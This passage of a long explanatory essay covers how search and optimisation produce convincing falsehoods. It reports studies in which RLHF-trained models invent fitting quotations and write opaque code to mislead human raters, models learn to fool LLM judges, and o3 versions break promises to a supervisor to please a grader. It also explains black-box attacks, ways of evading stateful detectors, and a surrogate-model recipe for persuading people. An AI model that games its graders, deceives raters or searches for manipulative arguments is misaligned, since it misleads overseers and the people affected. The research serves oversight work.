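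A checked proof also guarantees only the statement its author wrote down. Suppose a company proves that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that description. The company should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything can be proved from them, so the proof is valid but useless.

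Choosing the right definition can be difficult even for experts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes new debate rules to remedy obfuscated arguments. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem because it defined a stable argument using the probability of each subclaim given others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim by itself. A proof assistant would have rejected an invalid proof of that theorem, but it couldn't have determined which definition captured what the researchers meant by stability.

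An advocate who can't prove a false claim can still look for a true statement that readers will mistake for it. To catch this, readers have to compare the statement and its definitions with the claim in ordinary language, which is much less work than checking every step of a proof. But many claims about the world depend on facts that no proof can supply. A proof that a bridge will carry a certain load still relies on a measurement of the steel's strength.

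## How stronger search turns up more convincing falsehoods

When nobody can supply a proof, even a careful judge will sometimes accept a false claim. How much an advocate can gain from these mistakes depends on how often they happen and how many arguments the advocate can try.

### Combining the error rate with the number of tries

Let $q$ be the probability that a judge accepts a randomly chosen argument for a false claim. If an advocate tries $n$ arguments and the verdicts are independent, all of them fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. At least one succeeds with probability

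$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The table describes a hypothetical strict judge who accepts one in 1,000 arguments for false claims and one in 20 arguments for true ones. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the advocate finds an accepted argument if the claim is true, divided by the chance if it is false. The last column gives the belief in the claim of someone who started at 50% and then learned that the advocate had found an accepted argument.

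| Arguments tried | Success if the claim is true | Success if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.5% | about 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | about 1.6 | 61% |

The judge is equally careful in every row, but an accepted argument goes from being strong evidence for its conclusion to being almost no evidence. Someone who sees only the winning argument can't tell which row applies.

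Some searching is useful because it helps honest advocates too. With only one try, an honest advocate fails to convince this judge 95% of the time. The gap between the success rates of true and false claims is widest at about 78 tries, where true claims succeed 98% of the time and false ones 7.5%. With more tries, the gap narrows because the rate for true claims is already almost as high as it can go, while the rate for false ones keeps rising.

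Suppose the judge becomes ten times better at rejecting false claims, so that $q$ is 0.0001, and still accepts true ones as often as before. Then an advocate who makes 1,000 tries succeeds only 9.5% of the time, and the likelihood ratio is back to about 10. But with 10,000 tries, the advocate succeeds 63% of the time. For small $q$, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product $nq$, so a judge who is ten times better forces the advocate to make ten times as many tries. This helps much more if each try takes a person's attention than if the judge is a program that the advocate can run all night.

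A judge who becomes stricter about all arguments gets nearly the same effect at high search strength. If the judge accepts both true and false arguments ten times less often, the likelihood ratio after 1,000 tries is again about 10. But an honest advocate with a single argument now succeeds one time in 200.

### When there is nothing to find

The formula assumes that every false claim has some convincing argument waiting among the candidates. For many false claims there may be none. Suppose the advocate's pool contains arguments this judge would accept for only a share $s$ of false claims. To keep the average acceptance rate at $q$, the rate must be $q/s$ for those claims and zero for the rest. The chance of success, averaged over false claims, is then

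$$s\left[1-\left(1-\frac{q}{s}\right)^n\right]$$

With $q$ still 0.001 and $s$ at 20%, the advocate succeeds 0.1% of the time with one try, 7.9% with 100 tries and 19.9% with 1,000. The success rate never exceeds 20%, however long the advocate searches, and the likelihood ratio never falls below 5.

This judge and the earlier one make the same number of mistakes on single arguments, so only a strong search can distinguish them, not an ordinary accuracy test. The first judge fits the strong reading of the claim that people have adversarial examples, and the second fits the weak one.

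Real searches can do worse or better than the formula predicts. A thousand rewordings of one idea count as fewer than a thousand independent tries, but an advocate who learns from each rejection can do better than one who draws arguments at random. The pool of arguments also depends on the author. A search that stalls with one author may succeed with another, so a failed search is evidence about the judge and the author together.

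### Choosing the best of n

Many judges give scores instead of verdicts, and best-of-$n$ selection keeps whichever candidate scores highest. To measure how far this moves the output from what the author would ordinarily write, researchers use the KL divergence that also appears in the RLHF formula. Let $u$ be the share of possible answers that score lower than a given one. Selection makes an answer at rank $u$ more or less likely by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

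$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result is about 1.4 for the best of 10 candidates, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Once the number of candidates is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to study what happens when the score is only an approximation of what someone wants. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then searched for answers that the imitations liked and recorded the gold judge's scores. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score $R$ followed these curves:

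$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The second curve is for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at the best of 100, the selected answers would become worse than unselected ones only after roughly the best of five million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

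Larger imitations held up better under the same pressure, as did those trained on more comparisons. Imitations trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger model writing the answers did not exploit the imitation more, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of that model.

Random error alone doesn't easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the score is the true quality $X$ plus unrelated noise $Z$, both following bell curves centred on zero. An answer with a score of $\hat{x}$ then has an expected true quality of

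$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. Stronger selection then improves quality less than it appears to, but never lowers it. The curve can turn down only if the errors are of another kind. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the imitation learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the imitation will keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Similarly, trusting detailed arguments could serve a reader well until somebody writes the most detailed argument they can.

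A more recent result adds the amount of feedback to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, imagine answers whose true quality varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the score, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit holds because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest, so nobody can do better than the best covered answer. Beyond that point, more search may still raise the score, but there is no reason to expect true quality to rise with it. More feedback raises the limit very slowly. Doubling the limit means raising the number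 of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to about a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. It fitted very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest imitation. A curve in $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, so the diminishing returns are better established than their exact form.

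The gold judge in both experiments is a model, and the results can be interpreted in two ways when applied to persuasion. If the gold score stands for truth and the imitation for a reader, the falling curve describes a search that finds convincing falsehoods. If the gold score stands for the reader and the imitation for an attacker's picture of that reader, the same curve describes a failed attack, because the arguments score well with the imitation but don't persuade the reader. Gao and colleagues say their setting leaves out the first kind of error, in which the people giving the feedback approve of something that only looks right. Measuring that error requires human judges.

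### Human raters before and after RLHF

Wen's experiment, introduced in the first section, is the most direct attempt to test this. Wen and colleagues had people check the outputs of two language models, each with 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other solved programming problems. For each question about a passage, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice.

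Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Participants didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice. They earned more money for correct judgments.

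For the passage questions, the researchers trained with two rewards. One came from a model that imitated people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other from a model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming problems, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, because the students in a trial run had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

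| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Raters' errors overall, before | Raters' errors overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

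The models barely improved at either task. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. In the acceptance formula, writing more drafts raises $n$, while this kind of training raises $q$. After training, a single argument for a wrong answer was more likely to convince these readers than 100 tries would be to convince the strict judge under the formula.

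Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance of wrong outputs only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the second version's errors weren't just on harder questions. Lack of effort by the raters doesn't explain the result either, since they used the full three minutes on passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task, made more errors when judging the trained model, so a few easily persuaded raters can't account for the result.

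The raters' comments show how training changed the model's output. Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and in one case some of it supported the other answer. After training, the model still invented quotations, but they fitted its conclusion. It also argued consistently, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. The trained model's programs had fewer separate helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up trying to follow them and relied on tests. Some wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but had a mistake the rater could easily find.

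The researchers also trained models with the correct answer as the reward. Accuracy went up, and wrong outputs were much less misleading than when the reward imitated human approval. On passages, approval rose little, if at all, because the reward did not encourage good explanations and raters often marked themselves unsure. This supports the view that the effect came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

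Chandna and colleagues object that the model could rarely see enough of the passage to answer, and this applies fully to the first two rows of the table. The programming row has no passage to cut short, but its reward had a design weakness. Any program that handled the two easiest inputs earned full marks, so the training never penalised mistakes on harder ones. Still, the reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another.

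The experiment shows that readers with limited time accept more falsehoods when a search has targeted a reasonably accurate imitation of their own habits. It is less useful for predicting what a longer search would find, because each row compares one model before training with one after, and two points can't show whether readers would keep accepting more wrong answers or the rate would level off.

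### Judges that are themselves models

Language-model judges can read any number of arguments, so researchers can follow a search from start to finish. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without an answer key. Training made the model more likely to give the kind of answer the judge accepted. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by telling it to answer without extended reasoning. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. It accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy did not widen.

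Another of Zhou's experiments used no training, which makes it the closest match to best-of-$n$. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them, and Zhou kept the ones it rated highest. With one candidate, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The judge accepted about 45% of wrong programs, so 16 tries were more than enough to find a wrong program it would accept.

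A short calculation explains which models are most exposed. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

$$(1-a)f - am \;\leq\; 1-a$$

A model that is right 84% of the time therefore cannot have a gap above 16 points. Zhou's model was about that accurate when allowed to reason at length, and its gap after training was 8.6 points. For persuasion, this means the danger is greatest on questions the advocate usually gets wrong, which are often hard for the judge too.

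Search sometimes fails to turn up convincing falsehoods because there are almost none to find. Zhou made the judge solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and accept the answer only if it matched the judge's own. When the self-training loop was repeated with this rule as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem, as this one could 93% of the time, and answers short enough to compare. Chance also affects the outcome. When Zhou repeated the original loop with a model from another developer, only three of five runs led to the same inflated approval.

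Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether a better judge slows the hacking. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the same kind of mathematics problems. At each step, the model generated eight answers to each of eight problems, a frozen judge scored them, and training moved the model towards the higher-scoring ones. The judge received the problem and the solution and classified the final answer as correct or incorrect. The table gives the results for the smaller model, which got 33% of new problems right at the start. The columns headed "late" cover steps 101–150.

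| Judge (billions of parameters) | All answers accepted, start | All answers accepted, step 150 | Accuracy, step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 68% | 100% | 9% | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 57% | 91% | 25% | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 47% | 58% | 33% | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 60% | 91% | 11% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 60% | 88% | 30% | 28% | 76% |
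| OLMo 2 (1) | 62% | 100% | 2% | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 59% | 94% | 21% | 27% | 89% |

With every judge, acceptance went up while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Within each family of models, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Size was a poor predictor across families, though: the three largest judges ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers. A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before training began was a better predictor. Across all 12 pairings of judge and model, that ability had a correlation of −0.69 with how much the judge was eventually fooled, though with so few pairings the true figure could be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14.

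Better judges also took longer to fool. Wang measured how much of its initial resistance a judge had lost, counting only wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start. The weakest Qwen judge lost 30% of its resistance after about 14 steps, or some 900 scored answers, while the strongest took about 49 steps, or 3,200 answers. The strongest judge initially made a little over a third as many false acceptances as the weakest, so the increase is roughly what the formula would suggest, although the formula describes independent tries and this experiment used training. Few people would read even 900 answers.

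The answers that fooled the strongest judge were ordinary and didn't need strange strings of characters or appeals to authority. In one, about three people who draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, the model gets every number right but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepts the answer.

For the smaller model, the flat accuracy is weak evidence about judges, because rewarding correct answers didn't detectably improve it either. The larger model gained 5.4 points under that reward, so in its case the flat accuracy was due to the judge. Wang used only small models, one kind of problem, two to four runs per pairing, and judges that answered yes or no without reasoning first. The experiment is good evidence that better judgment reduces the damage from a search of this length, but it can't show how a far better judge would do against a far longer search.

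### Models that learn what the grader wants

In these experiments, training favours whatever the judge likes. A more capable model might work out that a judge exists and aim for its approval directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

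Asking the models directly would have been unreliable, because they might recognise a test and give the expected answer, so the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated program that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

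| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise nearly as often before it had learned from any documents, so most of the difference came from the copy that believed honesty would earn the reward and behaved honestly. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. In 14 programming tests about harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This trend was strong on some tests and mixed on others. Behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

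A model trained to persuade a judge might learn more than a fixed set of convincing errors. If it keeps track of what its judge wants, it could adjust to a new judge without a new search. Its good behaviour during a test would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. But the graders here are programs that score code, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would treat a human reader's approval the same way.

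### The price in accuracy

There is a simple reason to expect persuasiveness and accuracy to come apart. An advocate who may say anything can use every accurate argument that an honest advocate could, and inaccurate ones as well. If $T(c)$ is the set of accurate arguments for a claim $c$ and $A(c)$ the set of all arguments for it, then

$$\max_{a \in A(c)} p_J(c \mid a) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in T(c)} p_J(c \mid a)$$

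The two sides of the inequality are equal whenever the most convincing argument is accurate, and a judge who checks facts makes that more likely. The inequality therefore doesn't imply that false statements persuade better. But nothing keeps a search that rewards only persuasion inside $T(c)$.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that the training and prompting methods that made language models more persuasive in political conversations also made their factual claims less accurate. This leaves open whether the false claims themselves persuaded people. A model pushed to produce many facts, for example, might persuade through quantity alone and also get more of them wrong.

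Training a model for approval can do similar harm even when the model isn't told to persuade. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In a test with a marketplace setting, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Checking each statement would not catch paltering, just as it would not catch selectively presented evidence.

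*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also examined how learning to persuade affects a model's own grasp of the facts. The researchers collected fabricated claims that a model had made to a stubborn listener at various stages of training, then asked versions of the model from different stages whether each claim was true. Later versions accepted more of the same fabrications as genuine evidence. Versions made more mistakes when asked in their persuading role than when asked directly.

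However, fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the search were finding subtler lies. In this case, pressure to persuade seems to have made the fabrications cruder and the model less able to notice them. A reader who checks might catch such claims more easily, but a developer who relies on the trained model to check its own claims would miss more of them.

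## What an attacker learns by questioning the judge

Zhou and Wang could run their searches because a language model can judge thousands of answers by the same standards, whereas a human reader would get tired or change standards. How much this limit protects the reader depends on what an attacker can learn from each verdict. Researchers classify attacks on image classifiers by the same criterion.

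### Four levels of access

With full knowledge of a network, an attacker can compute the gradient, so a single calculation shows which way to move every pixel.

An attacker who sees only numerical scores has to estimate the gradient by trial and error, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) did in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. They added a faint random pattern to a picture, then subtracted the same pattern, and compared the probabilities that the network gave the target label $y$. If adding the pattern $u_i$ raised the probability, it pointed at least partly in the right direction. Averaging over $n$ patterns of strength $\sigma$ gives the estimate

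$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(y \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

A bare label reveals much less than a score, because it stays the same until the picture crosses the boundary between two labels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues got round this by adding random noise to the picture many times and using how well the target label held up as a substitute score. The Boundary Attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with a picture that already gets the label the attacker wants, such as a photograph of a Dalmatian. It then makes random changes that bring the picture closer to one of a cat, and keeps only those that leave the label as "Dalmatian". In one example, people clearly saw a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still reported a Dalmatian. A persuader could similarly start with a weak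 claim that the reader accepts and strengthen it in small steps, dropping any step that the reader rejects.

An attacker with no access to the judge can use a surrogate model (a model that predicts the judge's verdicts) to search for a persuasive argument, and hope that it also persuades the judge. The judge cannot notice this search because it requires no queries to the judge.

### How many queries an attack takes

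Recent attacks that use only a classifier's labels need far fewer queries than earlier ones, largely because they begin with better guesses. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that bases its first alteration on patterns that classifiers are known to be sensitive to. One version fooled a network on 37% of pictures within ten queries.

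Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with one correctly labelled picture of the target class and tries many varied versions of it. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, moving an image towards an example of the target class produced the target label 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for moving it towards some other picture.

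| What the attacker sees | Goal | Queries | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Any wrong label | 7 predictions and 37 gradients | Very small change | Brendel and colleagues |
| Scores for all labels | Chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% success | Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues |
| Top label and its score | Chosen label | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% success | Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues |
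| Label only, 2017 | Any wrong label | 1.2 million | Very small change | Brendel and colleagues |
| Label only, 2018 | Chosen label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% success | Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues |
| Label only, 2026 | Any wrong label | Up to 1,000 | 97.5% success | Liu, Zhang and colleagues |
| Label only, 2026 | Chosen label | Up to 5,000 | 40.2% success | Yuan, Shen and colleagues |

These counts are only roughly comparable, since the networks differ and the attack in the last row could change each pixel four times as much as the 2018 attacks. That attack's success rate rose to 77.4% when it had 30 example pictures instead of one. A persuader who knows which arguments have convinced similar readers would have a similar advantage.

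Hiding information from the attacker slows the search but doesn't remove the weakness. The Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those of attacks that used gradients. It also worked on networks trained in a way that hid their gradients, which had made a simple gradient attack fail. So even though nobody can compute a gradient through a reader's mind, that is not evidence that the reader lacks adversarial examples. Making the network more robust protects it much better than hiding information does. Yuan, Shen and colleagues, working with small pictures, succeeded within 5,000 queries 81% of the time against an ordinary network, but only 5.7% of the time against adversarially trained ones.

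### What verdicts from people cost

A reader who accepts or rejects an argument gives the attacker a label, and one who rates their belief from 0 to 100 gives a score. People may also explain what they find unconvincing, which no image classifier does. An attacker can learn from a specific objection which sentence to change, so one objection could be as useful as many accept-or-reject answers.

But people are slow. At one minute each, 10,000 verdicts take about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. At $15 an hour, that costs $2,500. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a commercial image classifier that cost $2.40 per 1,000 queries, or about $24 for 10,000. At one minute per query, the 2.7 million queries in their label-only attack would take one person over 20 years of full-time work.

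People are also inconsistent, so the attacker needs several verdicts to learn what one verdict from a classifier would reveal. Suppose readers accept two arguments about half the time each, but the true rates differ by $\Delta$. To pick the better argument with 95% probability, the attacker needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{1.35}{\Delta^2}$$

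independent verdicts on each.

| Difference in acceptance | Verdicts per argument | Arguments covered by 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 34 | about 290 |
| 10 points | 135 | 74 |
| 5 points | 541 | 18 |
| 1 point | about 13,500 | fewer than one |

Noise therefore protects people mainly against searches that improve an argument in small steps. An attacker can quickly spot an argument that exploits a large systematic error. If readers accept one argument 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, fewer than ten verdicts on each are usually enough to tell them apart.

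Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved a related limit in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* for problems with a single best solution and a smooth slope towards it. When answers are noisy, the error of any method without gradients shrinks at best with the square root of the number of queries, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. With noisy gradients, it takes only about twice as many. Asking people which of two options is better gives the same rate as asking for numerical ratings. The search is slow because people compare similar options less reliably. If they were equally reliable however similar the options were, the error could shrink much faster. The theorem doesn't apply directly to arguments, because they don't form a smooth slope, but a rougher problem is unlikely to be easier.

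### A judge who remembers

The calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, but one person can't give 541 independent verdicts on the same argument. Readers remember their earlier verdicts, and they may start to wonder why someone keeps showing them slightly different versions.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a similar defence for image classifiers. Their system stores the pictures from each account and flags an attack when a new picture is too close, on average, to the 50 stored pictures most similar to it. They set the threshold to flag only 0.1% of ordinary training pictures. The Boundary Attack still succeeded every time, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, or one every 51 queries. That is about as often as possible, because the system needs 50 earlier pictures before it can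 flag an attack. If the provider closed the account after each detection, the attacker would need hundreds of accounts to make one adversarial example.

Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own defence by rotating, brightening or otherwise disguising the pictures. An attack that estimated gradients still triggered at least a hundred detections on average. People would probably become suspicious well before the fifty-first version of an argument, but an attacker can disguise an argument more thoroughly than a picture.

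Remembering past queries is less useful against an attack that needs few of them. Blacklight, another defence that looks for similar queries, never detected the 2026 attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) points out that such defences may also mistake harmless queries, such as a series of stills from a security camera, for an attack. Likewise, a reader who distrusts anyone who revises an argument will turn away honest advocates who have corrected a mistake.

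### The Go champion with no memory

Nobody has found a human counterpart to KataGo's blunder with the ring of stones. People who debate the result online disagree about how reassuring that is. Some are reassured that, even though there is so much to gain from such a trick, no one beats Go champions by playing strange moves that confuse them, and stage magicians have not turned their methods into weapons.

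Others reply that nobody has run such a search on a person. The attack on KataGo relied on an opponent that didn't change between games, so to do the same to a human champion, an attacker would have to wipe the champion's memory after every game, perhaps millions of times. A champion might have a similar weakness that only such a search could find.

Con artists and cults have been searching for persuasive arguments for generations. A swindler who makes ten pitches a day, 300 days a year, makes 90,000 in 30 years, which is more than the number of queries many attacks on classifiers need, and can teach the best pitches to others. But each pitch goes to a different person, and few swindlers keep careful records. They can also succeed by finding more gullible people instead of better arguments, so they have little reason to work out what would convince a careful sceptic.

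This history is decent evidence that no short, simple speech would make almost anyone believe almost anything, because somebody would probably have found it by chance. It is much weaker evidence about what a long search for arguments that work on one particular person would find.

### Pooling verdicts from many people

A human reader remembers earlier attempts, but an attacker can move on to a new reader who hasn't seen them. Many people can also judge at the same time, so 10,000 one-minute verdicts might take an afternoon. Developers who use RLHF already pool the verdicts of many raters, and publishers and political campaigns do something similar.

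For every article it published, the US media site Upworthy ran a randomised test that showed visitors different combinations of headline and image and counted how many people clicked each. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) collected 32,487 of these experiments in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Matias and colleagues later warned in a correction that faulty randomisation may have affected 22% of them. A publisher can easily collect verdicts this way, although clicks measure curiosity rather than belief.

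Political campaigns test persuasion more directly. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. The average number of viewers per advertisement ranged from about 350 to 720, depending on the type of election. At the typical price of $2.50 per person, a test with 500 viewers costs $1,250.

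| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The corrected figure of 1.4 comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Features such as tone, emotion and type of speaker were poor predictors of which advertisements would work, and the patterns changed from one election to the next. Campaigns therefore learned something from testing that they could not have learned from general theories of persuasion. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10–13% of its media budget on such experiments, because a small improvement adds up over millions of viewers.

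Even so, this is a weak search. By the formula above, picking the better of two advertisements whose effects differ by 1.4 points would take about 6,900 yes-or-no verdicts on each. Numerical ratings and adjustments for party loyalty reduce that number, but a test with a few hundred viewers can still easily favour the worse advertisement. Campaigns also had few advertisements to choose from, since each costs around $15,000 to make. A language model can write thousands of arguments for much less.

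Logged conversations provide more detail. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o to train a model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's belief. At an average of nine minutes each, those conversations took about 8,400 hours of human attention, or four years of full-time work for one person. The researchers then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change belief the most. This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 percentage points on average, but raised it by only about 0.6 for commercial models.

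### What an average hides

Pooling finds the argument that works best across a group, which may not be the best argument for anyone in it. If $p_i(a)$ is the probability that person $i$ accepts argument $a$, then for a group of $M$ people

$$\max_a \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_a p_i(a)$$

The left side is the best acceptance rate for a single argument that everyone hears. The right side is the rate if each person hears the argument that works best on them. Suppose each of ten arguments always convinces a different tenth of the population and nobody else. Every argument then has an acceptance rate of 10%, so a pooled search cannot rank them, yet an attacker who knew which argument to use on whom would convince everyone. The averages would be the same if each argument instead had a 10% chance of convincing any given person.

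Telling the two cases apart requires data on individuals, which pooled datasets often lack. The Upworthy Research Archive, for example, contains only aggregate results, according to its *About the Archive* page. If a dataset records traits such as age, sex or party, an attacker can split the results by them, but this reveals only the weaknesses associated with those traits. When Hewitt and colleagues split their data by gender and party, the results were broadly similar in each group.

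Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models persuaded people better when given information about each person, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it, and their age and politics. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. This suggests that the hidden differences between people are small, or at least that such information doesn't reveal them. The result doesn't rule out weaknesses that an attacker could find only by trying many arguments on the same person.

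A conversation gives the attacker some of that individual access, because each reply shows how the person reacted to the last argument. In the same study, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Part of that gain may come from length, since people in a nine-minute conversation read far more than 200 words.

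## Models of the reader as substitutes for the reader

When Hackenburg and colleagues had a model choose each reply from a dozen or more, nobody read the ones it rejected. The model had learned from earlier conversations how people react, and it took the next person's place while the search went on. An attacker with a limited supply of human verdicts can use any such surrogate model in the same way:

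1. Collect people's verdicts on ordinary arguments.
2. Train a model to predict those verdicts.
3. Search against the model for as long as the computing budget allows.
4. Show the few best results to new people.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate arguments and wants 34 human verdicts on each, enough to detect a 20-point difference in acceptance. At 25 cents a verdict, this costs $85,000. If a surrogate model first narrows the candidates to 50, the human verdicts cost $425.

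### When a success carries over

The saving is real only if the surrogate makes the reader's mistakes as well as the reader's correct judgments. Let $q$ be the share of arguments for false claims that the reader accepts, and let $t$ be the same share among arguments that have already fooled the surrogate:

$$t = P(\text{reader accepts} \mid \text{surrogate accepts})$$

The attacker gains from the surrogate only to the extent that $t$ exceeds $q$. In this table, the reader and the surrogate each accept 5% of arguments for false claims.

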